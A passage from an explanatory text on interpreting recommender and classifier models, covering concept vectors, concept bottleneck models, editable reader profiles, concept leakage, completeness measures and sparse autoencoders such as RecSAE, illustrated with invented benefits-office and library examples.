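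One word can also stand for several concepts. Some people use "funny" for slapstick and others for dry satire. Göpfert and colleagues split the taggers into groups and fitted a vector for each group. They then moved each person to the group whose vector best fitted that person's tags, refitted the vectors, and repeated both steps until the groups stopped changing. To test this, they renamed the tags "zombies", "ghosts" and "vampires" to "monsters", with each person using the new tag in only one of the three senses. Accuracy on the new tag rose from 71.8% with one vector to 89.2% with several.

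The researchers also compared the vectors with 100 people's judgements of films on attributes such as "scary". On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, the vectors fitted to tags scored 0.20 with one sense per word and 0.39 with several. Part of this gain may be artificial, because they matched each rater to the sense that best explained that rater's answers. Vectors fitted directly to other raters' comparisons did better, at 0.52 and 0.67.

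A recommender can use the vectors to respond to requests. If a user at (1, 0) asks for something funnier, and the vector for "funny" is (0.6, 0.8), a step of 0.5 moves the user to (1.3, 0.4). The score of an item at (0, 2) then rises from 0 to 0.8. Moving users in this way improved recommendations in the researchers' tests, but all the users were simulated. In the film test, the simulated users also interpreted tags using the system's own vectors, which the researchers admit gave the system some advantage.

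In a model that scores items by dot products, a step along a vector always changes a reader's score for an item in the same direction, so the model can't represent a reader who likes moderately violent crime novels but neither gentle nor brutal ones. Fitting the vectors in a hidden layer of a neural network avoids this restriction, though it raised accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

### Concept bottleneck models

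If a model may not have learned the concepts we care about, we can build them in. In a *concept bottleneck model*, one part, g, predicts a score for each named concept from the input x, and a second part, f, computes the output from those scores alone. The output is f(g(x)).

Suppose the benefits office builds such a model with two concepts, "undeclared income" and "missing document". The decision score is 2 × (undeclared income) + 1 × (missing document) − 1.5, and the office checks any claim that scores above zero. For Rosa, the first part of the model predicts 0.8 and 0.4, so her score is 1.6 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.5 and the office selects her claim. A caseworker then finds that she did declare her income and changes the 0.8 to 0. Her score falls to −1.1, and her claim is no longer selected. Rosa can dispute the reason for the check, and correcting it changes the decision immediately.

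Koh and colleagues tested this design on the bird task, with 11,788 photographs, and on grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays through ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. They trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, the second part learned from the true concept values. In the sequential version, it learned from the first part's predictions. In the joint version, both parts learned together, with a setting that balanced accuracy on the concepts against accuracy on the final answer.

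| Model | X-ray grade, typical error (grades 0 to 3) | Bird species, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. An obvious reason is that radiologists assess the same ten concepts when they set the grade. Entitlement to a benefit is similar, because legislation defines it through concepts such as savings and residence. No such definition exists for a claim worth checking or a book that Tom would enjoy, so a bottleneck would probably reduce accuracy more for those categories.

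When the researchers corrected two of the ten predicted X-ray concepts using the radiologists' values, the typical error fell from over 0.4 to about 0.3. They simulated these corrections rather than having doctors make them. In the bird experiments, they also assumed that experts never make mistakes about a visible attribute and that all birds of a species have the same attributes, so the gains there are optimistic.

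A bottleneck can also reduce reliance on artefacts. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misclassified 63% of the test pictures, compared with 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. A concept such as a black wing is less closely tied to any one background because many species share it. The researchers stress that the benefit depends on which concepts are on the list.

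Correcting a concept changes only the model's output. Swelling may be a good sign of arthritis without causing it, so setting "swelling" to zero could lower the predicted grade even though treating the swelling would not change the disease. An official who tells Rosa "if you had declared this income, we would not have selected your claim" is likewise describing how the model behaves.

### Editable profiles of readers

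*Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations* (Mysore, Jasim and colleagues, 2023) presents LACE, a recommender built on the same idea. LACE describes each person with a short list of concepts from a large inventory. It compares every concept with every sentence in the documents the person has read, and keeps the concepts closest to at least one sentence. The person can mark a concept as wanted or unwanted, rename it, delete it or add another, and the recommendations change to match.

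A short list of words would lose most of what makes one reader different from another. LACE therefore also gives each concept a *personalised value*, which is a weighted average of the sentences that belong to it. If sentence j has the embedding s_j and belongs to concept i with weight q_ji, the value is

V_i = Σ q_ji s_j / Σ q_ji, summed over the sentences j.

Suppose two readers both have "crime fiction" in their profiles. One reads police procedurals whose sentences lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), which with equal weights gives the concept the value (2, 0). The other reads village mysteries whose sentences lie at (1, 2) and (−1, 2), which gives it the value (0, 2). LACE ranks documents by these values, so the two readers get different lists from the same concept.

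Mysore and colleagues tested LACE on six datasets covering scientific papers, TED talks and the matching of papers to reviewers. They report that it ranked items better than several comparable systems, and that participants in a user study significantly improved their recommendations by editing their profiles. They wanted the profile to be readable and did not try to make the whole model transparent, so the profile doesn't fully explain the recommendations.

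More readable profiles may contain less of the information a model needs. *Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) compares concept profiles with profiles made up of the documents themselves. The documents preserve finer detail, which probably improves search results, but a long list of them is tedious to edit.

Newer systems write the profile as ordinary text. Öncel, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations*, generate descriptions of clothes, film trailers and songs from the images, video and sound, without titles or artists' names. A language model combines the descriptions of a person's past choices into a profile that the person can edit. The researchers report that adding this to existing recommenders did not significantly reduce accuracy and gave better results than *TEARS* (2024), an earlier system with editable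 summaries.

For people with a known history, Öncel and colleagues let the system base recommendations on an embedding from matrix factorisation instead of the text, because this is more accurate. They also tested edits with the same kind of tags, such as film genres and colours, that they used to train the part of the system that reads the profile. These tests show that a reader can ask for more horror films, but not that the profile includes everything that affects the recommendations.

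*CLEAR* (2026) describes an editable profile in a working commercial recommender. A randomised test indicates that what people add to their profiles influences what they see. The existing ranking models remain in place, so the profile adds to their output but does not explain all of it.

People may also approve of a profile that contributes little to recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music listeners that showed only a weak correlation between how well listeners felt a profile represented them and how well it worked for recommending music.

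### Leakage

Even in a strict bottleneck, a concept's score may contain information beyond what its name suggests, which is called *leakage*. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that decides whether a person in a picture is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". This makes the final answer more accurate, but anyone who reads the score as a statement about age will misunderstand it.

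Leakage could bring filing times back into the benefits model. Suppose the second part of that model is now a small network, and the first part produces these scores for "missing document":

| | Filed by 22:00 | Filed after 22:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Document missing | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Document present | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The rounded scores are always right about the document, so a test of concept accuracy would show no problem. But the exact scores also reveal who filed late, and the second part can use that to select claims. Rosa would hear that a document was missing when the model had responded to her filing time.

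Correcting a leaky concept may not improve a model's predictions. Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model mainly to predict the final grade, with little weight on predicting the concepts. When they replaced its concept scores with the true values, its error rose slightly.

#### Measuring the extra information

A common measure of leakage compares the predicted concept Ĉ with the true concept C. It uses *mutual information*, written I, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines leakage about the task as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), meaning that the predicted concept gives more information about the correct final answer Y than the true concept does. Concept scores can also leak information about one another.

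For the benefits model, suppose the claims are spread evenly over the four cells, and that 80% of late claims and 20% of the rest contain an error, whether or not a document is missing. The true concept is then independent of errors, so I(C; Y) = 0. The predicted scores reveal the filing time, which reduces the uncertainty about errors from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the leakage is about 0.28 bits.

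*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* uses a simpler test. It trains one linear classifier to predict the answer from the true concept values and another to predict it from the predicted values, then measures how much more accurate the second is. In the example, the true values would allow 50% correct predictions. A linear classifier can split the predicted scores at only one point, and the best split gives 65%. A more flexible classifier could treat 0.3 and 0.9 as late and reach 80%, so the linear test would miss half of the leak.

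*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested another measure of this kind and also found that the choice of classifier mattered. XGBoost, which builds sequences of decision trees as Rotterdam's model did, was the most reliable. Most of the tests used artificial data, where the researchers could control the amount of leakage.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs on two published measures, with one training run for each:

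| Design | Leakage about the task | Leakage between concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard concept bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| ECBM | 0.002 | 0.000 |

A concept embedding model gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, to recover some accuracy. The longer list leaves more room for information other than the concept. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) predicts that such models leak more than ordinary bottlenecks, which agrees with these figures.

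According to *Measuring What Matters*, ECBM's leakage is close to zero because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. An auditor who checked only for leakage would therefore pass a model whose stated reasons had no influence on its decisions.

#### Closing the leak and what it costs

The simplest remedy is a *hard* bottleneck, which rounds every score to 0 or 1 before the second part receives it. In the benefits example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1, so the score no longer conveys the filing time. The first part could still pass on the filing time by scoring some documents incorrectly, but a test of concept accuracy would reveal those errors.

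*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) trains models with a penalty for information beyond the concepts. It reports that these models were more accurate than every other bottleneck tested and improved steadily with each concept a person corrected. It also finds that hard bottlenecks start far lower in accuracy and improve slowly when a person corrects only a few concepts, but eventually do well if the person corrects a large share.

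Some designs add a direct path from the input to the decision, so that information can bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* points out that concept-based models can lose a lot of accuracy if the decision has to use the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues had already suggested a direct path for incomplete lists of concepts, but warned that it makes correcting a concept less reliable, because the same concept may also influence the decision through that path.

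That drawback may be acceptable for a film recommender. It is harder to accept for the benefits office, because the Court of Justice requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied". The office does not meet that requirement if it cites a missing document when the filing time determined the decision.

### Completeness

If accuracy depends on information outside the list, it helps to know how much. *Completeness* measures how far a set of concepts is enough to account for a model's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define it on the assumption that complete concept scores would contain everything needed to predict the model's output. We can express it as the share of the model's accuracy above chance that the concepts recover:

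completeness = (accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the model − chance).

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, guessing would be right 50% of the time, and a classifier that has only the concept scores is right 80% of the time. Completeness is then (80 − 50) / (90 − 50) = 75%.

Completeness measures the missing quarter but doesn't identify its cause. The model may use a category that people lack or a familiar concept that nobody put on the list, or the concept scores may be inaccurate.

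Leakage can make a set of concepts look more complete than it is. If the benefits model with the leaky scores is right 80% of the time, its scores for "missing document" recover all of that accuracy, so completeness appears to be 100%, even though the true values for that concept recover none of it. Researchers should therefore calculate completeness from true concept values where they are available, or at least report the leakage alongside the completeness score.

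Developers can try to close the gap with a longer list of concepts, but Koh and colleagues needed people to mark the concepts in the training data, which is expensive. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) cites several projects that instead use language models or similar methods to generate concepts and refine them for a task. This saves labour, but each added concept is another score that can leak information, and *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* explains that even accurate scores may not mean what their names suggest. Because a language model writes its list in words, the list probably stays close to concepts that people already have.

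### Categories outside the list

A researcher who starts with a list of concepts can't discover any that the list leaves out. Suppose the librarian has a probe for every subject heading in the catalogue and runs them on the loan model that recommended picture books to Tom. She may find directions for crime novels, gardening and picture books, each with a fairly good score. Her results wouldn't show whether the model also uses Tuesday afternoons, because that isn't a subject heading.

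Kim and colleagues define a concept by a set of examples, so she could test for the window by collecting loans made between 16:10 and 16:50 on Tuesdays and fitting a vector to them, even without a word for the group. But she would have to suspect the window first. Yelton likewise thought of garbled text only after opening the files.

Kim and colleagues describe an interpretation as a translation from the model's space to the space of human concepts, and accept that it may fail to explain parts of the model's space. Hewitt and colleagues picture human concepts and the model's concepts as overlapping sets. In this picture, probes and concept activation vectors can detect only what lies in the overlap, so the model may still depend on something outside it even when they find nothing.

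A bottleneck deals with such categories by excluding them. A strict bottleneck without leakage could not select claims by filing time unless filing time was on its list of concepts. This may suit a public authority, which has to justify each ground for a decision anyway and may be better off losing some accuracy than using a ground it can't defend. A bottleneck doesn't help a library that wants to find the patterns its loan model has learned about readers, because the bottleneck is a different model without those patterns.

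## Techniques that start from the model's own categories

The librarian could run a program that breaks the loan model's embeddings into parts, look at which readers and books go with each part, and only then try to name it. This would replace testing the model for one subject heading after another.

The main tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that represents an embedding with a few active latents out of many, in the hope that each latent has one meaning. Researchers developed the technique on language models and have since applied it to recommenders, mostly with public data on films, music and shopping.

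### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input, and designers add a restriction to keep it from simply copying. A sparse autoencoder has many latents but may use only a few of them for any one input.

Let x be a reader's embedding. The *encoder* calculates a strength for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero:

z = Top-k(W_enc (x − b)).

W_enc is a table of learned weights, and b is a learned point that the encoder subtracts first. The *decoder* has one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by the latent's strength and adds up the results to rebuild the embedding:

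x̂ = W_dec z + b.

Training reduces the *reconstruction loss* |x − x̂|², the squared distance between the original embedding and the rebuilt one. This loss doesn't depend on titles, genres, or whether a person could interpret a latent.

The small library model that packed three patterns into two dimensions illustrates this rewriting. It placed gardening books at (1, 0), Polish novels at (−0.5, 0.87) and driving-test guides at (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for each of these directions, and b is zero. For someone who borrows only Polish novels, the strengths are −0.5, 1 and −0.5. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the 1, and the decoder rebuilds the embedding exactly. The second latent therefore represents Polish novels, although neither coordinate of the embedding meant anything alone.

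A reader of both gardening books and Polish novels has the embedding (0.5, 0.87), which gives latent strengths of 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Setting k = 1 removes one of the two interests and gives a squared error of 0.75, while k = 2 keeps both at half their proper strength and reduces the error to 0.25. A larger k therefore preserves more of the embedding but leaves more latents for a person to interpret.

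Latents outside the top k receive no correction during training, so some may never become active. RecSAE, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for recommenders, trains these *dead latents* with a second loss, |e − ê|². Here e = x − x̂ is the part of the embedding that the active latents failed to rebuild, and ê is an approximation of e produced by the strongest dead latents.

Some designs encourage sparsity with a penalty instead of a fixed limit, as *From Knots to Knobs* (2026) explains in its background. A common penalty is the sum of all the strengths. Wang and colleagues chose the limit because this penalty also shrinks strengths that should stay large, and because its weight needs careful tuning for each type of recommender.

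### Labelling a latent and testing the label

After training, a latent is only a number that is high for some users. RecSAE attaches a label to it in four steps:

1. For each latent, collect the ten cases that activate it most. A case consists of a user's history and the item that the recommender ranks first for that user.
2. Pick five of the ten at random. A language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, reads them and writes one sentence about what the latent responds to.
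3. Give the language model this label and ten new cases, made up of the other five strong ones and five random ones in which the latent was inactive.
4. Have it predict the activation in each new case on a scale from 0 to 10, counting anything above 5 as active.

The label's score is the share of the ten cases that the language model gets right. Wang and colleagues call this score precision and count a label as verified if it scores 0.8 or more.

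Half the test cases are inactive, so a language model that always answered "inactive" would score 0.5, as would random guessing on average. With only ten cases, a meaningless label can also pass by luck. Random guessing gets at least eight out of ten right with a probability of (45 + 10 + 1) / 1,024, or about 5.5%, so about 55 of 1,000 meaningless labels would pass. This figure is only an illustration, since a language model probably doesn't guess at random, but a test with more cases would reduce the problem.

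A wrong label can also pass for a reason other than luck. Suppose an autoencoder trained on the invented loan model has a latent that is active for exactly the loans in the Tuesday window. The language model is given only titles, so it labels the latent "picture books". On average, 75% of the active cases are picture books and 85% of the inactive ones are not. The expected score is (5 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.85) / 10 = 0.80, and the label would pass about two times in three. It would then count as verified, and if a catalogue displayed it, Tom would again read that he likes picture books. Šekrst and Geld warn about names that, like this one, describe something that merely occurs alongside what the latent tracks.

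Labels that are too broad can easily pass the test when the inactive cases are random. If a latent responds only to Polish crime novels, the label "crime novels" will rarely fail, since few random cases involve crime novels. A stricter test would draw the inactive cases from readers of other crime novels.

### What RecSAE found

Wang and colleagues applied RecSAE to four recommenders. BPRMF uses matrix factorisation, LightGCN uses the network of links between users and items, and SASRec and TiMiRec use the order in which a person chose items. The researchers trained each model on four datasets, covering groceries on Amazon, films on MovieLens, songs on Last.fm and local businesses on Yelp. Each embedding had 64 numbers, which RecSAE expanded to 1,024 latents, with eight active at a time.

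The recommenders learned only from ID numbers, not titles or descriptions, but some latents in SASRec responded to gluten-free baking mixes, *Star Trek* films or songs by the Beatles. In 15 of the 16 combinations of recommender and dataset, the two items that most activated a latent were, on average, more alike than the two that most activated an original dimension.

The number of labels that passed the test was much smaller than the number of latents:

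| Recommender | Amazon | MovieLens | Last.fm | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPRMF | 110 of 1,009 (11%) | 138 of 1,019 (14%) | 138 of 1,019 (14%) | 63 of 672 (9%) |
| LightGCN | 130 of 1,020 (13%) | 92 of 701 (13%) | 138 of 1,024 (13%) | 74 of 831 (9%) |
| SASRec | 157 of 1,004 (16%) | 111 of 970 (11%) | 111 of 970 (11%) | 173 of 1,017 (17%) |
| TiMiRec | 193 of 994 (19%) | 81 of 804 (10%) | 227 of 997 (23%) | 141 of 956 (15%) |

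These are counts of distinct labels. The MovieLens and Last.fm entries are identical for BPRMF, and also for SASRec. Two different datasets are unlikely to produce the same two figures twice, so at least one entry in each matching pair may be a copying error. These entries don't affect the overall ranges of 63 to 227 labels and 9% to 23%.

Between 77% and 91% of the labels therefore failed, though many failed narrowly. On the Amazon data, most latents scored above 0.6 in the three recommenders that Wang and colleagues plotted.

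They also labelled the 64 original dimensions for comparison, and between 1 and 11 of those labels passed. RecSAE produced more verified labels in every setting, but it had 16 times as many units to label. For LightGCN on Amazon, 3% of the labels passed for the original dimensions and 13% for RecSAE. For SASRec on Amazon, the share was 16% for both, so RecSAE's larger count there came entirely from having more units.

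#### What the experts checked

Three recommendation experts rated 100 labels from 1 (irrelevant to the items) to 4 (all the items share the key similarity), and the average was 3.89. All 100 labels had already passed the automatic test, so this high average doesn't apply to the majority of labels, which failed it. Agreement among the experts was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The low kappa is less worrying than it looks, because when nearly all the ratings are 4, chance agreement is already high and a few differences reduce kappa a lot.

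A label can suit a latent's items and still miss what they have in common. One SASRec latent responded to three places on Yelp: a Mexican restaurant and bar, a hot-chicken restaurant and an American restaurant. The language model's label described Southern-style places serving American comfort food. But all three are in Nashville, which fits the Mexican restaurant better than comfort food does. Wang and colleagues' second labelling method, which picks out words that are frequent in a latent's items and rare elsewhere, included "Nashville" in its top three words. A latent for one city makes sense in a recommender trained on visits, since people mostly review places near home.

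#### Changing a latent to see what happens

The labelling test shows only that a latent and a concept go together. To find out whether the latents affect recommendations, Wang and colleagues multiplied the strength of one latent at a time in SASRec, rebuilt the embedding and produced new top tens. They then measured how often a top ten contained an item matching the latent's label:

| Dataset | Strength × −10 | Unchanged | Strength × 10 |
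|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 9.3% | 30.1% | 43.2% |
| MovieLens | 3.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% |
| Last.fm | 11.2% | 23.3% | 32.3% |

The share of matches for other labels changed by at most half a percentage point. This is better evidence that the labels relate to what the recommender does than the experts' ratings are. But the middle column shows that when a latent was active at its normal strength, most top tens contained nothing that matched its label. The language model wrote and tested the labels using the strongest cases, but most cases are weaker.

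### What gets lost in the rewriting

An autoencoder's latents can explain a recommendation fully only if they contain everything the recommender uses. Wang and colleagues tested whether they do by replacing the recommenders' original embeddings with ones rebuilt from the latents. They scored the results with NDCG@10, which measures how near the top of the list each recommender placed an item that the user chose next.

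SASRec's score fell by 24% on Last.fm, 9% on Amazon and 7% on MovieLens, while LightGCN's score on MovieLens did not change. The paper describes performance as "largely stable", which seems generous for Last.fm. RecSAE does not change the working recommender, so the loss does not affect users' recommendations. But it makes the explanations incomplete, because a listener who saw all eight of her active latents would still miss something that affected her recommendations.

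More active latents can nearly close the gap. In *From Insight to Intervention*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2026) considered between 36 and 56 active latents for SASRec. Rebuilding reduced the score from 0.1204 to 0.1202 on MovieLens and from 0.0202 to 0.0197 on Yelp. But few people would read an explanation with 40 parts, and Wang and colleagues found that allowing more active latents usually meant fewer labels passed the test.

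Another approach is to train the autoencoder to preserve the recommender's predictions as well as its embeddings. A small error in an embedding may not matter, or it may swap two books whose scores were almost equal. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* (Arviv, Elisha and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a term to the training loss. If ŷ is the recommender's score for a user and an item, and ỹ is its score after the autoencoder has rebuilt both embeddings, the added term is the average of (ŷ − ỹ)². Without this term, the rebuilt embeddings gave rankings that differed considerably from the original ones. When the term had too much weight, the items that activated each latent became less similar to one another, so an intermediate weight worked best.

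A designer can avoid the gap altogether by making the recommender's own embeddings sparse. *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions* (Vančura and Alves, 2026) reports that this made embeddings up to ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy, and up to 100 times smaller with a 2.5% loss. The active dimensions also grouped items into segments people could interpret. A library would have to replace its recommender to use this method, whereas it could add an autoencoder to its existing one.

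### Popularity and other patterns that titles don't show

Arviv and colleagues trained autoencoders on two recommenders, matrix factorisation and a neural network, using film and music datasets. They had GPT-4.5 label the latents, then compared the labels with the genres in the datasets. In the matrix factorisation model for films, all of the 50 films that most activated the "comedy" latent were comedies, and all of the top 50 for "horror" were horror films. Other labels matched less well. In the neural network, only 48% of the top 50 for "crime" were listed as crime films. The researchers attribute this partly to missing genre labels in the dataset.

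Some latents followed a period instead of a genre. In the neural network, 98% of the 50 films that activated one latent most strongly were action films from the 1990s. Another latent responded to popularity, and the ten films that activated it most strongly were on average among the most popular 1%. A cataloguer wouldn't treat popularity as a subject, and a language model that read only the ten titles might well describe them as blockbusters or adventure films.

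The table of results includes only latents that matched a concept. For the matrix factorisation model, it lists 16 matches among the autoencoder's 22 latents for films, but only ten among its 70 for music. Arviv and colleagues mention some narrower musical latents in their text, so some of the remaining 60 are explained, but they do not report how many nobody could name.

Ahmadov and Mansoury found popularity latents without using labels at all. They invented two kinds of user, 409,600 of each. One kind had chosen 50 items from the most popular tenth of the catalogue, and the other had chosen 50 from the least popular tenth. For each latent, they calculated

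d = (mean for popular − mean for unpopular) / s,

where s combines the spread of the latent's activations in the two groups. If a latent averages 3 for the first group and 1 for the second, and s is 1, then d = 2 and the latent is strongly linked to popularity. The method requires somebody to suspect popularity in the first place, but it needs no words for what the latent represents. A librarian could test the loan model in the same way, with invented readers who borrow only on Tuesday afternoons.

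The researchers then weakened the latents with high values of d and strengthened those with very negative values. After this, 57% of the MovieLens catalogue appeared regularly in recommendations, compared with about 48% when they applied the same adjustments to randomly chosen latents. The comparison is needed because almost any disturbance of a recommender might bring up some unusual items. The advantage was smaller on Yelp, and at one setting the random latents did slightly better.

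The same control can serve the owner's interests. Arviv and colleagues strengthened one latent in Bob Dylan's embedding and moved him into the top 30 for people who mostly listened to metal and had shown no interest in him. An explanation based on the altered latents would be faithful, but it would not show listeners that someone had made the change.

### Split and absorbed concepts

The reconstruction loss is low for any set of latents that rebuilds the embeddings well, even if the set divides concepts awkwardly. In *feature splitting*, one concept is split across several latents. An autoencoder for a library might have no latent for crime novels but one for police procedurals and another for village mysteries.

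*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. Suppose an autoencoder has one latent for crime novels and another for Polish books, and uses both to represent a reader of Polish crime novels. If training produces a third latent for Polish crime novels, that latent alone is enough, and the sparsity rule favours using fewer latents. The general crime latent then stays inactive for these readers. Its label, "crime novels", has an exception that is hard to guess, and a test on the cases where the latent is most active would not reveal it.

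*Matryoshka* autoencoders are meant to address both problems. Alfasi and colleagues used one with 50 latents on their fashion recommender. The first five latents had to reconstruct the embedding on their own, then the first ten, and so on up to all 50. This prevents a general latent near the front from losing part of its concept to a narrower one further back, because the front latents must also reconstruct the embedding without the later ones.

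Their early latents were indeed general, but perhaps too general to be useful. Most of the first 22 were labelled only "Clothing, Shoes & Jewelry", while several later ones represented particular kinds of women's clothing or footwear. Alfasi and colleagues cite work on language models as evidence that the nested design reduces absorption. They compared their own model with an ordinary autoencoder on how well each preserved the recommender's rankings, and the two were almost equal. They did not measure how often concepts split or disappeared. When Arviv and colleagues tried the nested design, it made little difference for films, but for music the early latents represented broad audiences and later ones represented small scenes such as Nordic melodic death metal.

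Alfasi and colleagues chose six latents with labels about women's products and changed their strength for 50 users, each of whom received 50 recommendations:

| Strength of the six latents | Women's products | Men's products |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 52% | 32% |
| Unchanged | 53% | 31% |
| One and a half times | 54% | 30% |

The changes are in the expected direction but small, about 25 products out of 2,500 each way. Larger increases in strength raised the share of women's products further. The experiment did not test six randomly chosen latents for comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the popularity study. Weakening the latents mainly removed lingerie, bras and flat shoes, and brought in more jeans and sportswear. As the paper notes, the latents seem to represent particular types of women's clothing rather than gender in general, although it also calls them a "gender-sensitive axis".

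One of the six also shows that a latent can have a clear label without being coherent. Its label was consistently about women's clothing, but its items had one of the lowest scores for closeness in the recommender's embeddings, meaning the recommender did not treat them as similar.

### Comparisons with random and simpler methods

*User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes* (Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes two reasons critics have given to doubt that training a sparse autoencoder achieves much. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) showed that, on language models, autoencoders with random, fixed decoder directions could match fully trained ones when there were very many latents. If random directions do as well as learned ones, a neat label on a latent is weak evidence about the model. Cui and colleagues (2026) showed that autoencoders could fail to recover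 features known to be present.

Kozaczuk and colleagues at Amazon replied with a test in which they knew the right answer. They defined 75 types of shopper, such as "dog lover" and "new parent", and assigned two to six types to each of 100,000 invented customers. They had a language model write matching purchase histories, then turned these into embeddings. Their autoencoder recovered most of the 75 types at every embedding size they tried. An autoencoder with a nearly fixed random decoder matched it only when the embeddings were very small compared with the number of latents. With embeddings from a trained recommender, the ordinary autoencoder found directions for 73 of the 75 types (97%), while a simple clustering method found 52%.

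The test also measured splitting, where a single type is spread over several latents. With the largest of the compressed embeddings, the typical correlation between a latent and its best-matching type was about 0.35. It rose to about 0.70 when the researchers merged latents that pointed in similar directions, so splitting accounted for much of the mismatch. Researchers can't check mergers this way with real customers, because the true types are unknown.

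The researchers built the customers as mixtures of a few types, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder is designed to find. Their result therefore shows that the method works if real behaviour has this structure. All 75 types were also named human concepts, so the test can't show how an autoencoder handles a category that people have no concept for.

In a test on real film ratings, Kozaczuk and colleagues typed in descriptions of audiences, had a language model choose the autoencoder latents whose labels fitted, and ranked users by those latents. Clustering ranked users about as well, but the autoencoder gave a score to 98% of the users who belonged in an audience, compared with 81% to 85% for clustering. The latents also overlapped less than the clusters did. The five clusters that best described people who watched the *Jurassic Park* films all had labels about comedies, whereas the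 five best latents were about thrillers, action, comedy, sequels and science fiction.

This kind of search can reveal sensitive facts about people. On data about real shoppers, the two searches for life events, such as becoming a parent, found matching people about five times as often as random selection would, though the recommender's only information about these events was what people bought. Kozaczuk and colleagues warn that labels make sensitive facts easier to infer, but add that the owner can find and remove a sensitive latent once it is labelled. A library with labelled latents would have to protect them as carefully as its loan records.

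Two training runs may also give different latents. Training starts from random values, so one run might produce a single latent for crime novels and the next might split it in two, with almost the same reconstruction loss. A librarian who had labelled the first set could not then claim that her list was the model's own set of categories. Kozaczuk and colleagues averaged their results over five runs for shopping and two for films. This guards against a lucky run, but similar overall scores do not prove that each run produced the same latents. To check that, researchers would have to match the latents of separate runs one by one, much as Buckner recommends looking for a category in models of different designs.

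### The latents without a reliable label

When a RecSAE label fails, the language model may have described a meaningful latent badly, the autoencoder may have produced a latent with no single meaning, or the latent may represent a category that people have no concept for.

Llama-3-8B, a small model that saw five cases for each latent, missed Nashville, which is direct evidence of poor labelling. The information a labeller sees may matter even more than how capable it is, since no labeller could name the Tuesday window from a list of titles. Kozaczuk and colleagues had their language model rate its confidence in each name, and they report that confidence was lower for latents based on something outside the titles and categories it saw. Some of their film latents tracked how active a user was rather than what the user liked, so the researchers relabelled them. When they replaced Claude Sonnet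 4.6 with the open model Llama 3.3 70B in one run, their audience searches worked almost as well. However, Llama 3.3 70B is still far larger than the model in RecSAE, and they compared searches rather than how many labels pass a test.

The autoencoder also causes part of the problem. Splitting and absorption produce latents with odd boundaries, which a short sentence will describe badly. Repairing dead latents may make this worse, because it trains them on whatever the other latents failed to reconstruct, which need not have anything in common. The 24% loss on Last.fm is a sign that eight active latents were too few to represent the recommender's categories properly. If so, some of the missing labels belong to categories that RecSAE never separated out.

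There is much less evidence for categories without a human counterpart. If more accurate recommenders relied more on such categories, they would probably have fewer verified labels. On MovieLens, a smaller share of labels passed for the two more accurate recommenders (10% and 11%) than for the other two (13% and 14%), although two of these four figures are among the suspicious duplicates. On Amazon, a larger share passed for the more accurate recommenders (16% and 19%) than for the others (11% and 13%). Wang and colleagues conclude that better recommenders produce more interpretable concepts, which fits the Amazon figures but not the MovieLens ones.

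Bad labels and bad latents probably account for most of the failures, because researchers have observed both. A failed label is therefore poor evidence that a model has a category foreign to people. To get better evidence, a researcher could give the labeller everything the recommender had, including times, places and popularity, and see whether that produces a name. She could also retrain the autoencoder several times to see whether the latent reappears, and change the latent's strength to see whether the recommendations change accordingly. A latent that passed both of these tests and still had no name would be a good candidate for a category that people lack. The recommender studies have mostly examined the latents that did get names, so they offer few such candidates.

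## New words for categories that people lack

When nobody can name a latent, people can invent a name for it. Hewitt and colleagues, who pictured human and machine concepts as overlapping sets, propose coining words, or *neologisms*, for a model's concepts as a general policy, instead of stretching the meanings of existing words.

### The case for coining words

A familiar label encourages people to assume more than they have found. Researchers at OpenAI discovered a unit in a network that correlated reasonably well with whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think this was not a bad label, but they would write "sentiment_M", with M for machine, as a reminder that the unit probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has examined. They think this helps protect against *confirmation bias*, which here means finding human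 concepts in a model because we hope to find them.

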